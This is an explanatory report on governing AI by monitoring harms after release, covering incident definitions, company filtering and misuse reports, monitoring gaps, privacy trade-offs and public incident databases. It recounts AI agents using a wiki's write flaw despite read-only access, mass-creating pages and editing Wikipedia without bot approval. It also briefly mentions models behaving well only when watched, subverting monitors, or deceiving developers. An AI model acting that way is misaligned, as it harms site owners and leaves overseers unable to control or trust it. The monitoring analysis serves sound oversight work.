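# Governing AI by observing harm and designing countermeasures: how it works and who should do it

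## What it means to govern AI by observing harm and responding

Governing AI by observing harm and responding means watching AI systems after release, recording the harm they do, working out why it happened, changing something to reduce it, and watching again. A company can do this with its own products, and a government can require it by law. Policy writers use two terms for this method. Post-deployment monitoring means collecting and analysing information about an AI system and its effects once it is in use. Adaptive governance is the wider idea that rules and institutions should change as such information comes in.

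Under this method, some people get hurt before anyone acts. Its supporters accept this because they doubt that anyone can foresee most of AI's harms. Waiting may be unacceptable when a harm is irreversible, and the method needs other safeguards in those cases.

### The cycle

The cycle starts when someone observes a system in use. People who notice a harm report it, analysts measure how common and how serious it is, and investigators look for the cause. Whoever controls the system or its surroundings then chooses a countermeasure, which can be any change meant to reduce the harm, whether to the model, the product, its users' access, the surroundings or the law. After they apply it, observation starts again, because the countermeasure may fail or push the harm somewhere else.

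In an invented example, a chain of pharmacies puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about medicines. The chain is the deployer, the organisation that puts an AI system to use, and the company that built the chatbot is the developer. In March, customers hold 200,000 conversations with the chatbot, and pharmacists hear of 12 children who fell ill after a parent followed its advice on a dose. The 200,000 conversations are the exposure, the number of opportunities for the harm to occur. Dividing harms by exposure gives the harm rate, here 6 reported harms per 100,000 conversations. If only a quarter of the affected parents tell a pharmacist (a reporting rate of 25 percent), the true figures are 48 children and 24 harms per 100,000 conversations.

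The chain opens a root-cause investigation, which looks for why a failure happened in order to prevent another. Its engineers read the 12 conversations and find that the parents gave the child's weight in pounds while the chatbot calculated in kilograms, which more than doubled the dose. The chain could ask the developer to retrain the model, or could block dose questions altogether, but it chooses to add a small form that makes the parent pick a unit. In May the chatbot handles 300,000 conversations and pharmacists hear of 3 sick children, or 1 per 100,000. The form seems to have worked, provided that parents still report as often as they did in March. In June the developer replaces the model, so the chain has to check again.

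### How the method differs from approval and from fixed rules

Approval before release means scrutinizing an AI system before people can use it. The EU's AI Act, the main European law on the subject, requires a version of this for high-risk systems. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's published text, defines a conformity assessment as the process of demonstrating that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Under fixed rules, legislators decide in advance what to forbid or require, and the text stands until they amend it.

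The AI Act's history illustrates the weakness of writing rules early. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, with a scheme that sorted AI by the risk of each application. General-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, did not fit that scheme, so legislators had to add provisions for them partway through the legislative process. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (Reuel and Undheim, 2024) argues that the Act might have been largely ineffective for such models if they had taken off after it became law. The paper also objects to the Act's threshold for identifying models with systemic risk, 10^25 arithmetic operations in training, because better algorithms could produce equally capable models with less computation.

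The Commission can change the number by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, so Reuel and Undheim go too far when they say that nobody can update it. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, list other ways to adapt the Act without rewriting it. More importantly, they found that the adaptation mechanisms in four governance frameworks from the United States, China and the EU do not specify what kind of information should trigger a change. They do not think this is necessarily a defect, since detailed triggers would have to anticipate every contingency. But it does leave a gap between the people who collect evidence of harm and the people who can rewrite the rule.

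The EU has since closed that gap once, but slowly. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. In July 2026 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended it to ban AI systems that produce intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The recitals cite the widespread use of such systems since the Act's adoption as the reason. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the bans apply from 2 December 2026, 28 months after the Act entered into force. Developers whose image tools could foreseeably produce such images must have safeguards that reliably prevent them and must correct misuse that people observe or report.

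One law can therefore combine approval, fixed rules and observation, as the AI Act does. Alongside the conformity assessment, the Act includes a "post-market monitoring system", through which developers review experience from the use of their systems to identify any need for corrective or preventive action.

### Why AI invites this method

Approval works best when the assessor knows what a product is for. The AI Act defines a product's "intended purpose" as the use that the developer specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) gives examples of language models used in courts, health services and the screening of job applications. The harm from the same error can range from trivial to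 ruinous, depending on the setting.

Tests before release also miss failures that depend on context, because developers test under controlled conditions and look for failures they have already thought of. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) write that such tests miss behaviour that emerges only in use, deliberate attacks, and unanticipated uses. Stein and colleagues add that connecting a model to other tools can extend its abilities in unpredictable ways. This matters more as companies turn models into agents, which take actions such as browsing or running software to reach a goal. Testing is still useful. A test could have caught the pharmacy chatbot's confusion of pounds and kilograms if someone had thought to enter a weight in pounds.

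Updates also mean that the public may soon be using a different version of a system from the one an assessor examined. The AI Act partly addresses this with the category of "substantial modification", which covers changes after release that the developer did not plan for in the initial assessment and that affect compliance or alter the system's purpose. Smaller changes fall outside the category but can still alter what a system does in a particular setting. They can also happen without the deployer doing anything, as when the developer replaced the model underneath the pharmacy chain's website in June.

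### Where the idea comes from

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the underlying problem, known as Collingridge's dilemma of control, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society could still control it but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

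Genus and Stirling complain that people cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with Collingridge's answers to it. Collingridge wanted decisions that were easy to correct, technologies that tolerated error, and several technical options kept open so that society never relied on just one. Watching for mistakes was only part of his programme, because people who find a harm must still be able to change something in response. A pharmacy chain that had dismissed its pharmacists when it introduced the chatbot would have fewer ways to respond to the sick children.

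The dilemma is more severe for some technologies than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, compares the dilemma with forty years of environmental and safety regulation. Control was easiest where harm arose in a familiar way, as with pollution from burning fuel. Regulators eventually made car manufacturers cut emissions, though millions of polluting cars were already on the road. Control has been harder where the risk depends on how people behave once they have the technology, and where the technology is diffuse and hard to define. The article predates ChatGPT but already places AI among the diffuse technologies. Its optimism that regulators can catch up depends on the environment absorbing the damage in the meantime without sudden collapse.

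Environmental managers developed a practical response called adaptive management. A fisheries agency, for example, sets a catch limit, measures the stock and revises the limit, while the goal of a lasting fishery stays the same. Kolt and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI, but they draw on pandemics to add that where harm spreads quickly, acting early on poor information can do more good than acting later on good information. An agency can also revise its limits on schedule and still set them too high. The UCLA article recounts an argument by the ecologists Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters that political pressure pushes officials to read uncertain data optimistically and permit too much fishing.

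Reuel and Undheim applied the idea to generative AI. They describe traditional governance as slow, static and confined to a small set of actors, and contrast it with a version that is fast, changing and open to many. They want minimum standards that are binding rather than voluntary and that regulators revise as they learn. They concede several dangers, among them weak oversight, uncertainty for companies, and regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to steer its own regulator. Capture looks the most serious because, as they also observe, the companies that build the newest models hold most of the knowledge about them.

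Stein and colleagues focus on the evidence such revision would need. They propose linking information on which products and sectors use a model, how people use those products, and what harm follows. A complaint might reveal that one employer's screening tool discriminated against an applicant, and usage data could then show that many employers rely on the same tool. They want governments to take the lead because companies have limited incentives to share what they know. They call monitoring in other industries "at least partly effective", and more so where someone has a duty to follow up.

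In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser (2026) argue that legislators need not choose between regulating now, perhaps badly, and waiting until it is too late, because they can change a law once they know more. They recall that early railway authorities worried about passengers suffocating at speeds above 20 miles an hour and neglected exploding boilers, which were far more dangerous. The example supports revising rules, but it also shows that anyone who relies on observation can miss a serious harm while looking for the wrong one. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser also admit that hard-won rules tend to persist even when the evidence has changed.

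All of these proposals depend on the two conditions that the UCLA article draws from Collingridge's dilemma, knowledge and control. For AI, these conditions raise two practical questions. The first is whether anyone can see and measure harm in time to act on it. The second is who should monitor, investigate and respond, given that the companies best able to observe a system may have little reason to publish what they see.

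### What counts as an incident

The answers depend on which events people count. Here, an incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, as when a pharmacist catches a wrong dose recommended by a chatbot. Near misses are valuable because they can reveal the same causes as incidents without anyone being harmed.

Others define an incident differently. *Our First 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), a set of slides from the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported harms, explains why the database chose the word "incident". "Accident" and "failure" leave out intentional harm, and "hazard" does not describe an event. The database's definition includes alleged harm and near harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reserves "incident" for actual harm and puts near misses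 under "hazard" (Perset and Aranda, 2024, *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*). The AI Act defines only a "serious incident", which triggers a duty to report. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

One event can go through all three. A fraudster uses AI to imitate the voice of a woman's son and asks her to send money urgently. She is about to make the transfer when a bank employee grows suspicious and stops it. The table compares that outcome with one in which she sends the money.

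| | The bank employee stops the transfer | The woman loses her savings |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Hazard | Incident |
| AI Incident Database | Incident | Incident |
| EU AI Act | Not a serious incident | Serious incident if the loss is serious harm to property |

The stopped transfer enters the database because a bank employee stopped it. In their *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026), Atherton and McGregor accept a near harm only if something outside the AI system prevented the outcome, and they use a bank employee in this position as an example. If the voice-cloning tool had refused to copy the voice, the event would usually not qualify.

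The other two classifications are less certain than they appear in the table. The OECD definition treats psychological harm as harm to health, so if the call left the woman badly shaken, the event counts as an incident rather than a hazard, even though no money was sent. A lawyer might also argue that cloning the son's voice without consent breached his data-protection rights, which could bring the event within the AI Act's definition. Even then, nobody might have to report it, because the duty in Article 73 of the Act applies to providers (the EU's word for developers) of high-risk systems, and an ordinary voice-cloning tool would not normally count as high-risk.

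The meaning of "deployer" also differs. In the database, a deployer is anyone who intentionally uses the system in the event, including attackers, so the fraudster is the deployer. The AI Act's definition excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

In the US, California, New York and Illinois have added another category, the critical safety incident, which triggers reporting under their laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Sidhu and colleagues point out that California's version can include an event that has not yet caused harm, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Such an event could be reportable in California but fall outside the EU's definition of a serious incident.

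Even people who agree on a definition can count differently. The 6,173 in the database's title refers to reports, and several reports often describe one incident. Sidhu and colleagues consider it unsolved whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. The pharmacy chatbot made 12 children ill in March through a single error with units, which one archive could record as 1 incident and another as 12.

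## What developers and deployers can see

Developers are often best placed to notice incidents, because most conversations with commercial models pass through computers they own or rent. There are too many conversations for people to read them all, so companies run several layers of automatic checks and pass a small share of cases to human staff.

### From the first filter to human review

Sidhu and colleagues describe the usual sequence. During a conversation, filters and classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as "fraud" or "harmless") screen what the user writes and what the model produces. Slower, more expensive classifiers then examine the conversations that these flag. Other software periodically reviews stored logs, and staff sort the alerts into real incidents and false alarms.

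Suppose a fraudster asks a chatbot for a letter from a law firm that does not exist. The first filter may stop the request if it openly mentions deceiving someone, but a polite letter asking a client for a fee looks like ordinary office work. A slower classifier could assess the whole conversation, but it runs only on conversations the first filter flags. A review of stored logs has a better chance of catching the fraud because it can connect many accounts, though by then victims may have paid. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a real case of this kind. Scammers invented at least six law firms and reused the same "attorneys" at several of them. Investigators found no evidence of bar licences, and some of the firms' street addresses did not appear to exist, neither of which a filter could have detected from the conversation alone.

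Agents need checks on what they do as well as on what they write. An agent could steal a customer list by opening it, compressing it and uploading it to an outside server. Software can block a forbidden command before it runs, but each of these steps is ordinary by itself, so the theft may become obvious only when someone reviews the whole log. Google DeepMind's safety framework, as Sidhu and colleagues summarise it, allows for automatic monitoring of a model's written reasoning if the model becomes capable enough to undermine human control. Such monitoring could reveal a plan before the agent carries it out, if the written reasoning reflects what the agent is going to do.

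Plain mistakes are harder to catch than misuse. The pharmacy chatbot's 12 wrong doses would probably have passed every layer, because the parents asked permitted questions and received courteous answers. Staff can write filters only for problems they have thought of. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) observes that most organisations do not systematically list even the ways people might misuse their systems.

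Human reviewers can check facts outside the conversation, but false alarms limit how much they can do. Suppose 100 in a million conversations are harmful. A filter that catches 90 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest produces 90 genuine alerts and 9,999 false ones. If a slower classifier then keeps 90 percent of the genuine alerts and discards 99 percent of the false ones, staff have about 181 cases to read, of which 81 are genuine. The other 19 harmful conversations are missed. The company could catch some of them by making the filter more sensitive, but its staff would have more false alarms to read.

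Sidhu and colleagues also compared what 11 AI developers say in their published safety frameworks. Six explicitly describe monitoring their models' outputs, while the other five make vaguer commitments. About half describe a dedicated process for investigating and responding to incidents. Only Microsoft and NVIDIA clearly offer a way to trace or monitor what happens downstream. The comparison covers only public commitments, and a company may do more or less than it publishes.

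### Failures that people notice before machines do

Figures on how often automatic monitoring falls short are rare, but some are available for Microsoft's cloud services. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of incidents in those services from June 2020 to February 2024. People, including engineers and customers, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7 percent in other cloud services. The monitors also had a higher false alarm rate in generative AI services, at 11.0 percent compared with 3.8 percent.

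Part of the explanation is that nearly half of the services were still in development or preview. Engineers had also adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of cloud service. Chen and colleagues show one monitor that raises an alert when more than 4 percent of calls to a service fail within an hour. A model that answers every call promptly with nonsense would not trigger that alert, and users often had to report bad answers themselves. Engineers also resolved incidents faster when a monitor, rather than a person, had detected them, partly because the monitor's alerts often linked to a troubleshooting guide.

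In this study, an "incident" is a service failure, whether or not it harmed anyone. Of the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues examined closely, only 14.5 percent involved invalid output, and the rest were slow services or failed deployments. The 38.3 percent therefore does not estimate the share of harms to people that escape automatic detection. That share could well be higher, because a wrong dose does not produce an error message as a crashed server does. The study also could not count failures that neither people nor monitors noticed.

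### Studying use without reading conversations

Companies can also look for patterns across many conversations without anyone reading them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, does this with a tool called Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio. A model answers set questions about each conversation in a sample, such as what task the user is working on, and leaves out personal details. Software groups similar answers and drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. A second model writes a title and a short description for each remaining group, and a further check looks for personal information in the descriptions. Researchers see the descriptions and the counts.

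In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies with the tool: a laboratory at Stanford, another at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. Each received results from about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that the Stanford group found consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo, in over half of the conversations it studied. Testing before release could not have shown how common such work is, which matters for safety because errors in it do more damage. When the tool finds a group of conversations that break Anthropic's rules, the company passes the aggregate data to its safety staff.

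The method is much weaker at measuring how common a harm is. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that a model told to find a problem in every conversation will find one, however small. The instructions for describing groups also favour clear descriptions of harm, so ordinary legal guidance can be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same data produce different groups. Such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations. Anthropic withheld the results of one Oxford question because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading descriptions.

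Rare harms may not show up at all. If the minimum group size were 50, the pharmacy's 12 wrong doses could not form their own group. At best they would go unnoticed inside a larger group with a label like "parents asking about children's medicines".

### What companies publish about misuse

OpenAI has published reports on the misuse of its models since February 2024. By October 2025, it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that broke its rules, according to that month's update, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*. The reports describe who the users seem to be, what they asked for and how OpenAI responded, which usually includes banning their accounts.

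One case in the February 2026 report is a romance scam that probably operated from Cambodia and targeted men in Indonesia. The scammers advertised a fake dating service, used a chatbot as its receptionist and asked ChatGPT to draft messages pressing their targets for money. They also used ChatGPT for office work, including daily reports that estimated how much money they could get from each target. OpenAI thinks the scam probably defrauded hundreds of people a month, but its main evidence is what the scammers typed, and it could not verify their figures.

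Another case in the same report involved a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. The logs of these requests gave OpenAI evidence about the operation, and it would have learned much less if the user had not returned to have the reports edited.

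Such reports are good evidence that a kind of misuse occurs, but poor evidence of how often, because they contain only cases that a company found and chose to publish. The company may also have an interest in the subject. For example, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers accounts that criticised AI data centres and a network that spread false claims about a leak of ChatGPT data. However, OpenAI reported that most of the posts it identified attracted little or no engagement. Some companies also publish estimates of how common certain conversations are, as OpenAI has done for conversations about suicide.

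### Six kinds of monitoring

The broadest survey of what practitioners find difficult is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in March 2026. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) began with 23 papers and a draft list of categories. They then held three workshops in April and May 2025, for federal staff, outside experts and members of a NIST consortium, and extended the literature review to 87 papers. They report more than 250 participants in total, although the attendance figures for the three workshops add up to 216. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments by theme.

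The result is six categories of monitoring. The table combines what Rao and colleagues call gaps (neglected areas) and barriers (known obstacles).

| Category | Question | Main gaps and barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Few ways to compare models systematically; unclear baselines; gradual decline that is hard to detect; too little data with known correct answers; the burden of long-term tracking |
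| Operations | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs scattered across many machines; indirect costs, such as human labour, that are hard to track |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people and of high quality? | Little knowledge of who the users are, what they intend and how the system changes their behaviour; underused usage data; the burden of collecting feedback |
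| Security | Is the system safe from attack and misuse? | Deceptive behaviour by models that is hard to detect |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and rules? | Little tracking of breaches of terms of service; complex and changing policies |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | No settled measures of benefit; incident logs that miss widely spread harm; effects of open-weight models that are hard to follow |

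Human factors had the longest list. They also made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected them. One participant noted that the stakes depend on the user, who may be a child or a doctor. The pharmacy chatbot's mix-up over units also falls under human factors.

The single entry under security could undermine several of the others. If a model behaves well only when it detects monitoring, clean logs are weak evidence that it behaves well at other times. Workshop participants asked how anyone would recognise a model trying to subvert its own monitoring.

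Some problems affect all six categories, including cost, a shortage of qualified staff and the absence of trusted standards. One participant said it was unclear what to do after detecting an anomaly. A company that does not know how to respond can collect a lot of information without reducing any harm. NIST AI 800-4 summarizes expert comments and literature up to June 2025, so it cannot show how common each problem is.

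### Where the view ends

Developers can see least of how a model is used when they release its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model and run it privately, which leaves the developer with no conversations to filter and no accounts to ban. The developer cannot recall the model either, as a participant in the NIST workshops pointed out. In the Chinese campaign described above, the status reports mentioned AI models that the operators ran on their own machines. Strict monitoring of commercial models may push some determined users toward open-weight models, although open weights also let independent researchers examine a model without its developer's permission.

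A developer may also agree not to store a business customer's data. Filters can still screen those conversations as they happen, but nobody can review them later. Even when a developer keeps business data, it may exclude that data from its published research. Anthropic's pilot excluded its Team and Enterprise plans and customers who build Claude into their own products, so its findings describe people using consumer accounts.

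Much harm appears only after the conversation has ended. A log may contain the wrong dose for a child, but it will not record that the child became sick unless the parent returns to complain. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) concerns another network in Cambodia, which the company began to investigate after a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI does not know how much money the victims lost. Harm spread thinly over many people is even harder for a company to detect, and Sidhu and colleagues conclude that discovering it can depend entirely on reports from those affected. Outsiders also detect most of the incidents that become public.

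Even when the necessary information exists, it may be split among several organisations. In the pharmacy case, the developer might have the conversations, and the cloud host might know that the service ran normally. Only the chain, as deployer, hears from its pharmacists that children are ill, and it may not know that the developer has changed the model. Some deployers do not know which AI systems their own staff use, because employees use chatbots for work on personal accounts. People who misuse AI can also split their work between models, and OpenAI found in October 2025 that more of them seemed to be doing so. For example, a suspected Russian operation used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for another model that makes videos. Each company could then see only its own part of the operation.

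The companies could exchange more information, as OpenAI and WhatsApp did. But logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and contracts with business customers may also forbid sharing.

### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and often about other people who never agreed to take part. A company that keeps these conversations to look for harm creates a new harm if a thief, a curious employee or a government obtains them. Removing names is not enough, because a few details can identify someone, and the times and actions recorded in an agent's log can identify its user. But investigators need such details to work out why something went wrong. Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge this conflict in their proposals, which call for logs complete enough to trace an incident but with as little sensitive data as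 possible.

Aggregation is the most developed response, but it can leak private information. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested an attack on a self-run copy of Anthropic's tool, using invented medical conversations mixed with real public ones. It assumed that the attacker knew a person's age, gender and one symptom and could plant conversations in the data. The attacker recovered the medical history from up to 65 percent of the targeted conversations, and the confident answers were almost always correct. The automatic privacy check missed major leaks. Fewer conversations were vulnerable when the tool analysed more of them at once.

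Anthropic had commissioned its own test for the 2026 pilot, in which specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks with the results and could not identify any user. Anthropic considers it impractical to attack the tool by planting conversations, because outsiders do not learn a study's dates until it is over and the planted text would have to get through random sampling and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the test did not cover this attack, and that outside researchers or their acquaintances could know about a study in advance. Their experiment suggests that the risk grows as Anthropic admits more outsiders, although admitting them would also make the research more independent. It does not show that the real tool has leaked anyone's data.

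Differential privacy offers a firmer guarantee. It requires that adding or removing one record should barely change the probability of any published result. In its simplest form, if *M* is the analysis and *D* and *D′* are two sets of data that differ by one record, then for every set of possible results *S*:

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*)

A smaller ε means stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, one record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11 percent. *Urania* (2025) groups chatbot conversations with a differentially private method and describes each group only with keywords that several conversations share. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) used this system to study what people ask of Nano Banana, Google's image generator, without viewing individual images or conversations. A method that hides one person's contribution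 will also tend to hide a harm that affected only a few people. The protection covers only the published results, and the company may still hold the original conversations.

Retention limits reduce that remaining store. If a company deletes logs after 30 days, a breach exposes less data, but the company also loses evidence. If the parents in the pharmacy case had complained two months later, the engineers would have had no conversations to read and might never have found the cause. In August 2025, Anthropic extended retention to five years for consumers who let it train models on their data, and gave better detection of harmful use as one reason, according to a summary of its announcement by Plushcap (2025). The change did not apply to commercial customers.

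Controlled access means keeping the logs but restricting who may read them and for what purposes. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* says that the tool gives employees no access to raw conversations. Elsewhere, Anthropic tells users that its Trust and Safety team may read conversations flagged for breaking the rules. This keeps most conversations private while letting investigators examine suspicious ones in detail. But a false alarm can expose an innocent person's conversation to a stranger, and a harmful conversation may stay unread if no filter flags it. Outsiders also have to trust the company to enforce its restrictions. In the 2026 pilot, Anthropic approved the outside researchers' settings, ran the analysis and made the final decision on which results to hand over. The researchers were free to publish findings that embarrassed the company,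 but they could not check them against the conversations.

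## What users, researchers and public databases can see

People outside the AI companies can see the harm itself. A parent knows that the child is ill, and a shopkeeper knows that the bank refused the loan. But they rarely know which AI system was involved or whether the same thing happened to anyone else, so someone has to collect and compare their accounts. Journalists, volunteer researchers and the people who run a few public databases do most of this work.

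### A wiki full of agents

DseWiki is a German-language website about software development that Helmut Leitner hosts in Graz, Austria. For 25 years, anyone could edit it. In May 2026, AI agents started using it as a message board. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen* that the agents had to answer timed research questions, some within 13 seconds, and that later groups of agents received the same questions. When an agent posted its answer on the wiki, the next group could use it. The agents were supposed to have read-only access to the internet, but the wiki's old software let them save text through an ordinary page request.

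In six weeks the agents created about 4,584 pages, while DseWiki's human authors had written 2,640 since 2001. A moderator deleted pages by hand every evening for weeks, removing about 100 on the best days while some 400 new ones appeared. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, about half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". But anyone can register such a name, so the moderator could see the damage but couldn't confirm who was causing it.

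A group of independent researchers, the Nightingale collective, later worked out what had happened. They noticed that the agents stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, and inferred that the company's staff had found out and shut the agents down. Reuters published the story on 4 September. OpenAI confirmed it only afterwards and did not say when it had found out, but unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks. Also on 4 September, Leitner announced on the wiki's front page that AI agents had been very active there for months and that anyone who wanted to edit would now need a password from him.

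Publication prompted more people to search. Reuters reviewed the findings of six more investigators or groups, many of whom had looked for text from the wiki on other websites. By 9 September, researchers had identified at least 12 more sites (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who kept finding others. People outside OpenAI could search without its permission only because the agents had written on public pages rather than in a private system.

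The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, then checked its own sites. It found edits made without the approval that Wikipedia requires for bots, and failed attempts to misuse a public note-taking tool (Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*). It also found millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage in May. Wikimedia published these results on 5 October, almost five months after the outage. It attributed the activity to OpenAI's agents, but *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (Januschewsky, 2026) points out that OpenAI had not confirmed this. Wikimedia found the activity hard to trace even with its own security team, and warned that many smaller sites lack the resources for such an investigation.

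### How the public databases work

Four public collections turn stories like this one into searchable records. The AI Incident Database relies mainly on people. Anyone can submit a news story or other report, and a leaderboard encourages submitters to send more. Editors decide whether the event meets the database's definition of an incident and whether the report belongs to an incident already on file. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) used a copy of the database with 1,365 incidents. Dividing the 6,173 reports listed in the database's own slides by that number gives between four and five reports per incident.

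AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is an independent repository that also takes submissions from the public. It includes events that could have caused harm as well as those that did.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor depends much more on software, which scans news outlets that the OECD considers reputable, summarizes each event and explains why it classed the event as an incident or a hazard. This lets the monitor cover a story within hours, but the software can make mistakes, as it did in the wiki case. One entry, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026), dates the takeover to spring 2024. A second entry from the same day, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026), dates its start to May 2023 and places it in Germany. A third entry from two days later, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized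 Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), merges the takeover with a separate attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Someone who counted the monitor's entries by year could therefore record one event three times and put two of the three in years when it did not happen.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its events from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to sort them, so an event that the database's editors never received will be missing from both. One set of labels shows whether a person or an AI system caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it came before or after release. Another set sorts harms into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

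These labels matter to anyone searching for a pattern. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes because its founders expected reasonable people to classify the same event differently. Sidhu and colleagues note, however, that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. A search for "financial loss" in one scheme will therefore miss every incident that nobody has labelled. Schemes also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues observe that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a list of AI techniques drawn up before the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

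### Why sudden events dominate

All four collections depend heavily on news reports, which tend to cover events that happen on a particular day to people a reporter can find. AIAAIC builds this preference into its definition of an incident, a "sudden" event that "becomes public" and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. A self-driving car hitting a crowd fits that definition. But if a hiring tool gives applicants over 50 slightly lower scores, 10,000 of them might each become slightly less likely to get an interview. The total harm may be large, but it didn't happen on any one day, and none of the applicants has a reason to contact a newspaper.

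Coverage in English probably helps too. The wiki's moderator had been deleting pages since June, but the OECD's first entries appeared on 4 September, when Reuters published its story in English. Cornelißen adds that Reuters called DseWiki, which runs from Austria, a German website, and that other outlets repeated the mistake. The OECD's second entry also contains it. One case cannot show how large the language bias is, but a harm covered only by a local paper in Graz or Hanoi would have been less likely to reach any of these collections. OpenAI's name must also have helped, since few reporters would have investigated an unknown company's agents on a dormant wiki.

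Public databases, like the companies' own misuse reports, cannot show how common a harm is. The number of entries could rise because of more harm, more journalists covering the subject or more use of AI. Researchers need a measure of exposure, such as how much people use AI, to tell these apart.

### Asking a random sample

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, worries about the delay between the first sign of a new harm and the realisation that it affects a whole society. Tang knows of no observatory, in Taiwan or elsewhere, that can shorten this delay. The Public Digital Innovation Space (PDIS), an office Tang founded within Taiwan's government, proposes one in *AI adaptation*.

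The proposal starts with voluntary notification, which gives anyone who notices a possible hazard a place to raise it and find others in a similar situation. This resembles a public incident database and would have the same bias toward people who are confident enough to complain. So the proposal adds telephone surveys of a random sample, stratified so that each group appears in proportion to its share of the population. Such surveys mostly use multiple-choice questions, and interviewers cannot easily follow up an unexpected answer. To address this, PDIS proposes deliberative polling, in which several hundred to several thousand people, chosen to represent the country, discuss the subject in small groups by video. Officials would then quickly tell AI practitioners about new harms and set a boundary to steer their work. The whole review would happen at least twice a year.

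Surveys of random samples can find harms that nobody reports. Suppose 5 percent of the parents who use the pharmacy's chatbot put off seeing a doctor because its answer reassured them. Most of their children get better anyway, and nobody reports the delay. A survey of 1,000 of these parents would find about 50 who had waited, and could estimate the true share at roughly 3.6 to 6.4 percent. The same method could find people who have come to rely on a chatbot for decisions they used to make themselves, or who lost money to a scam and are too embarrassed to tell the police. Because a survey also includes people who weren't harmed, it can be used to estimate how common a harm is, which complaints alone can't show.

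Surveys often miss rare harms. In March the chatbot's mistake with units made 48 children ill in 200,000 conversations. A survey about a random 1,000 of those conversations would have about a four in five chance of finding no sick children, whereas the pharmacists heard of 12 because parents came in and told them. Respondents also cannot report that AI harmed them if they do not know it did. For example, an applicant whom a screening tool rejected may blame the recruiter or the economy.

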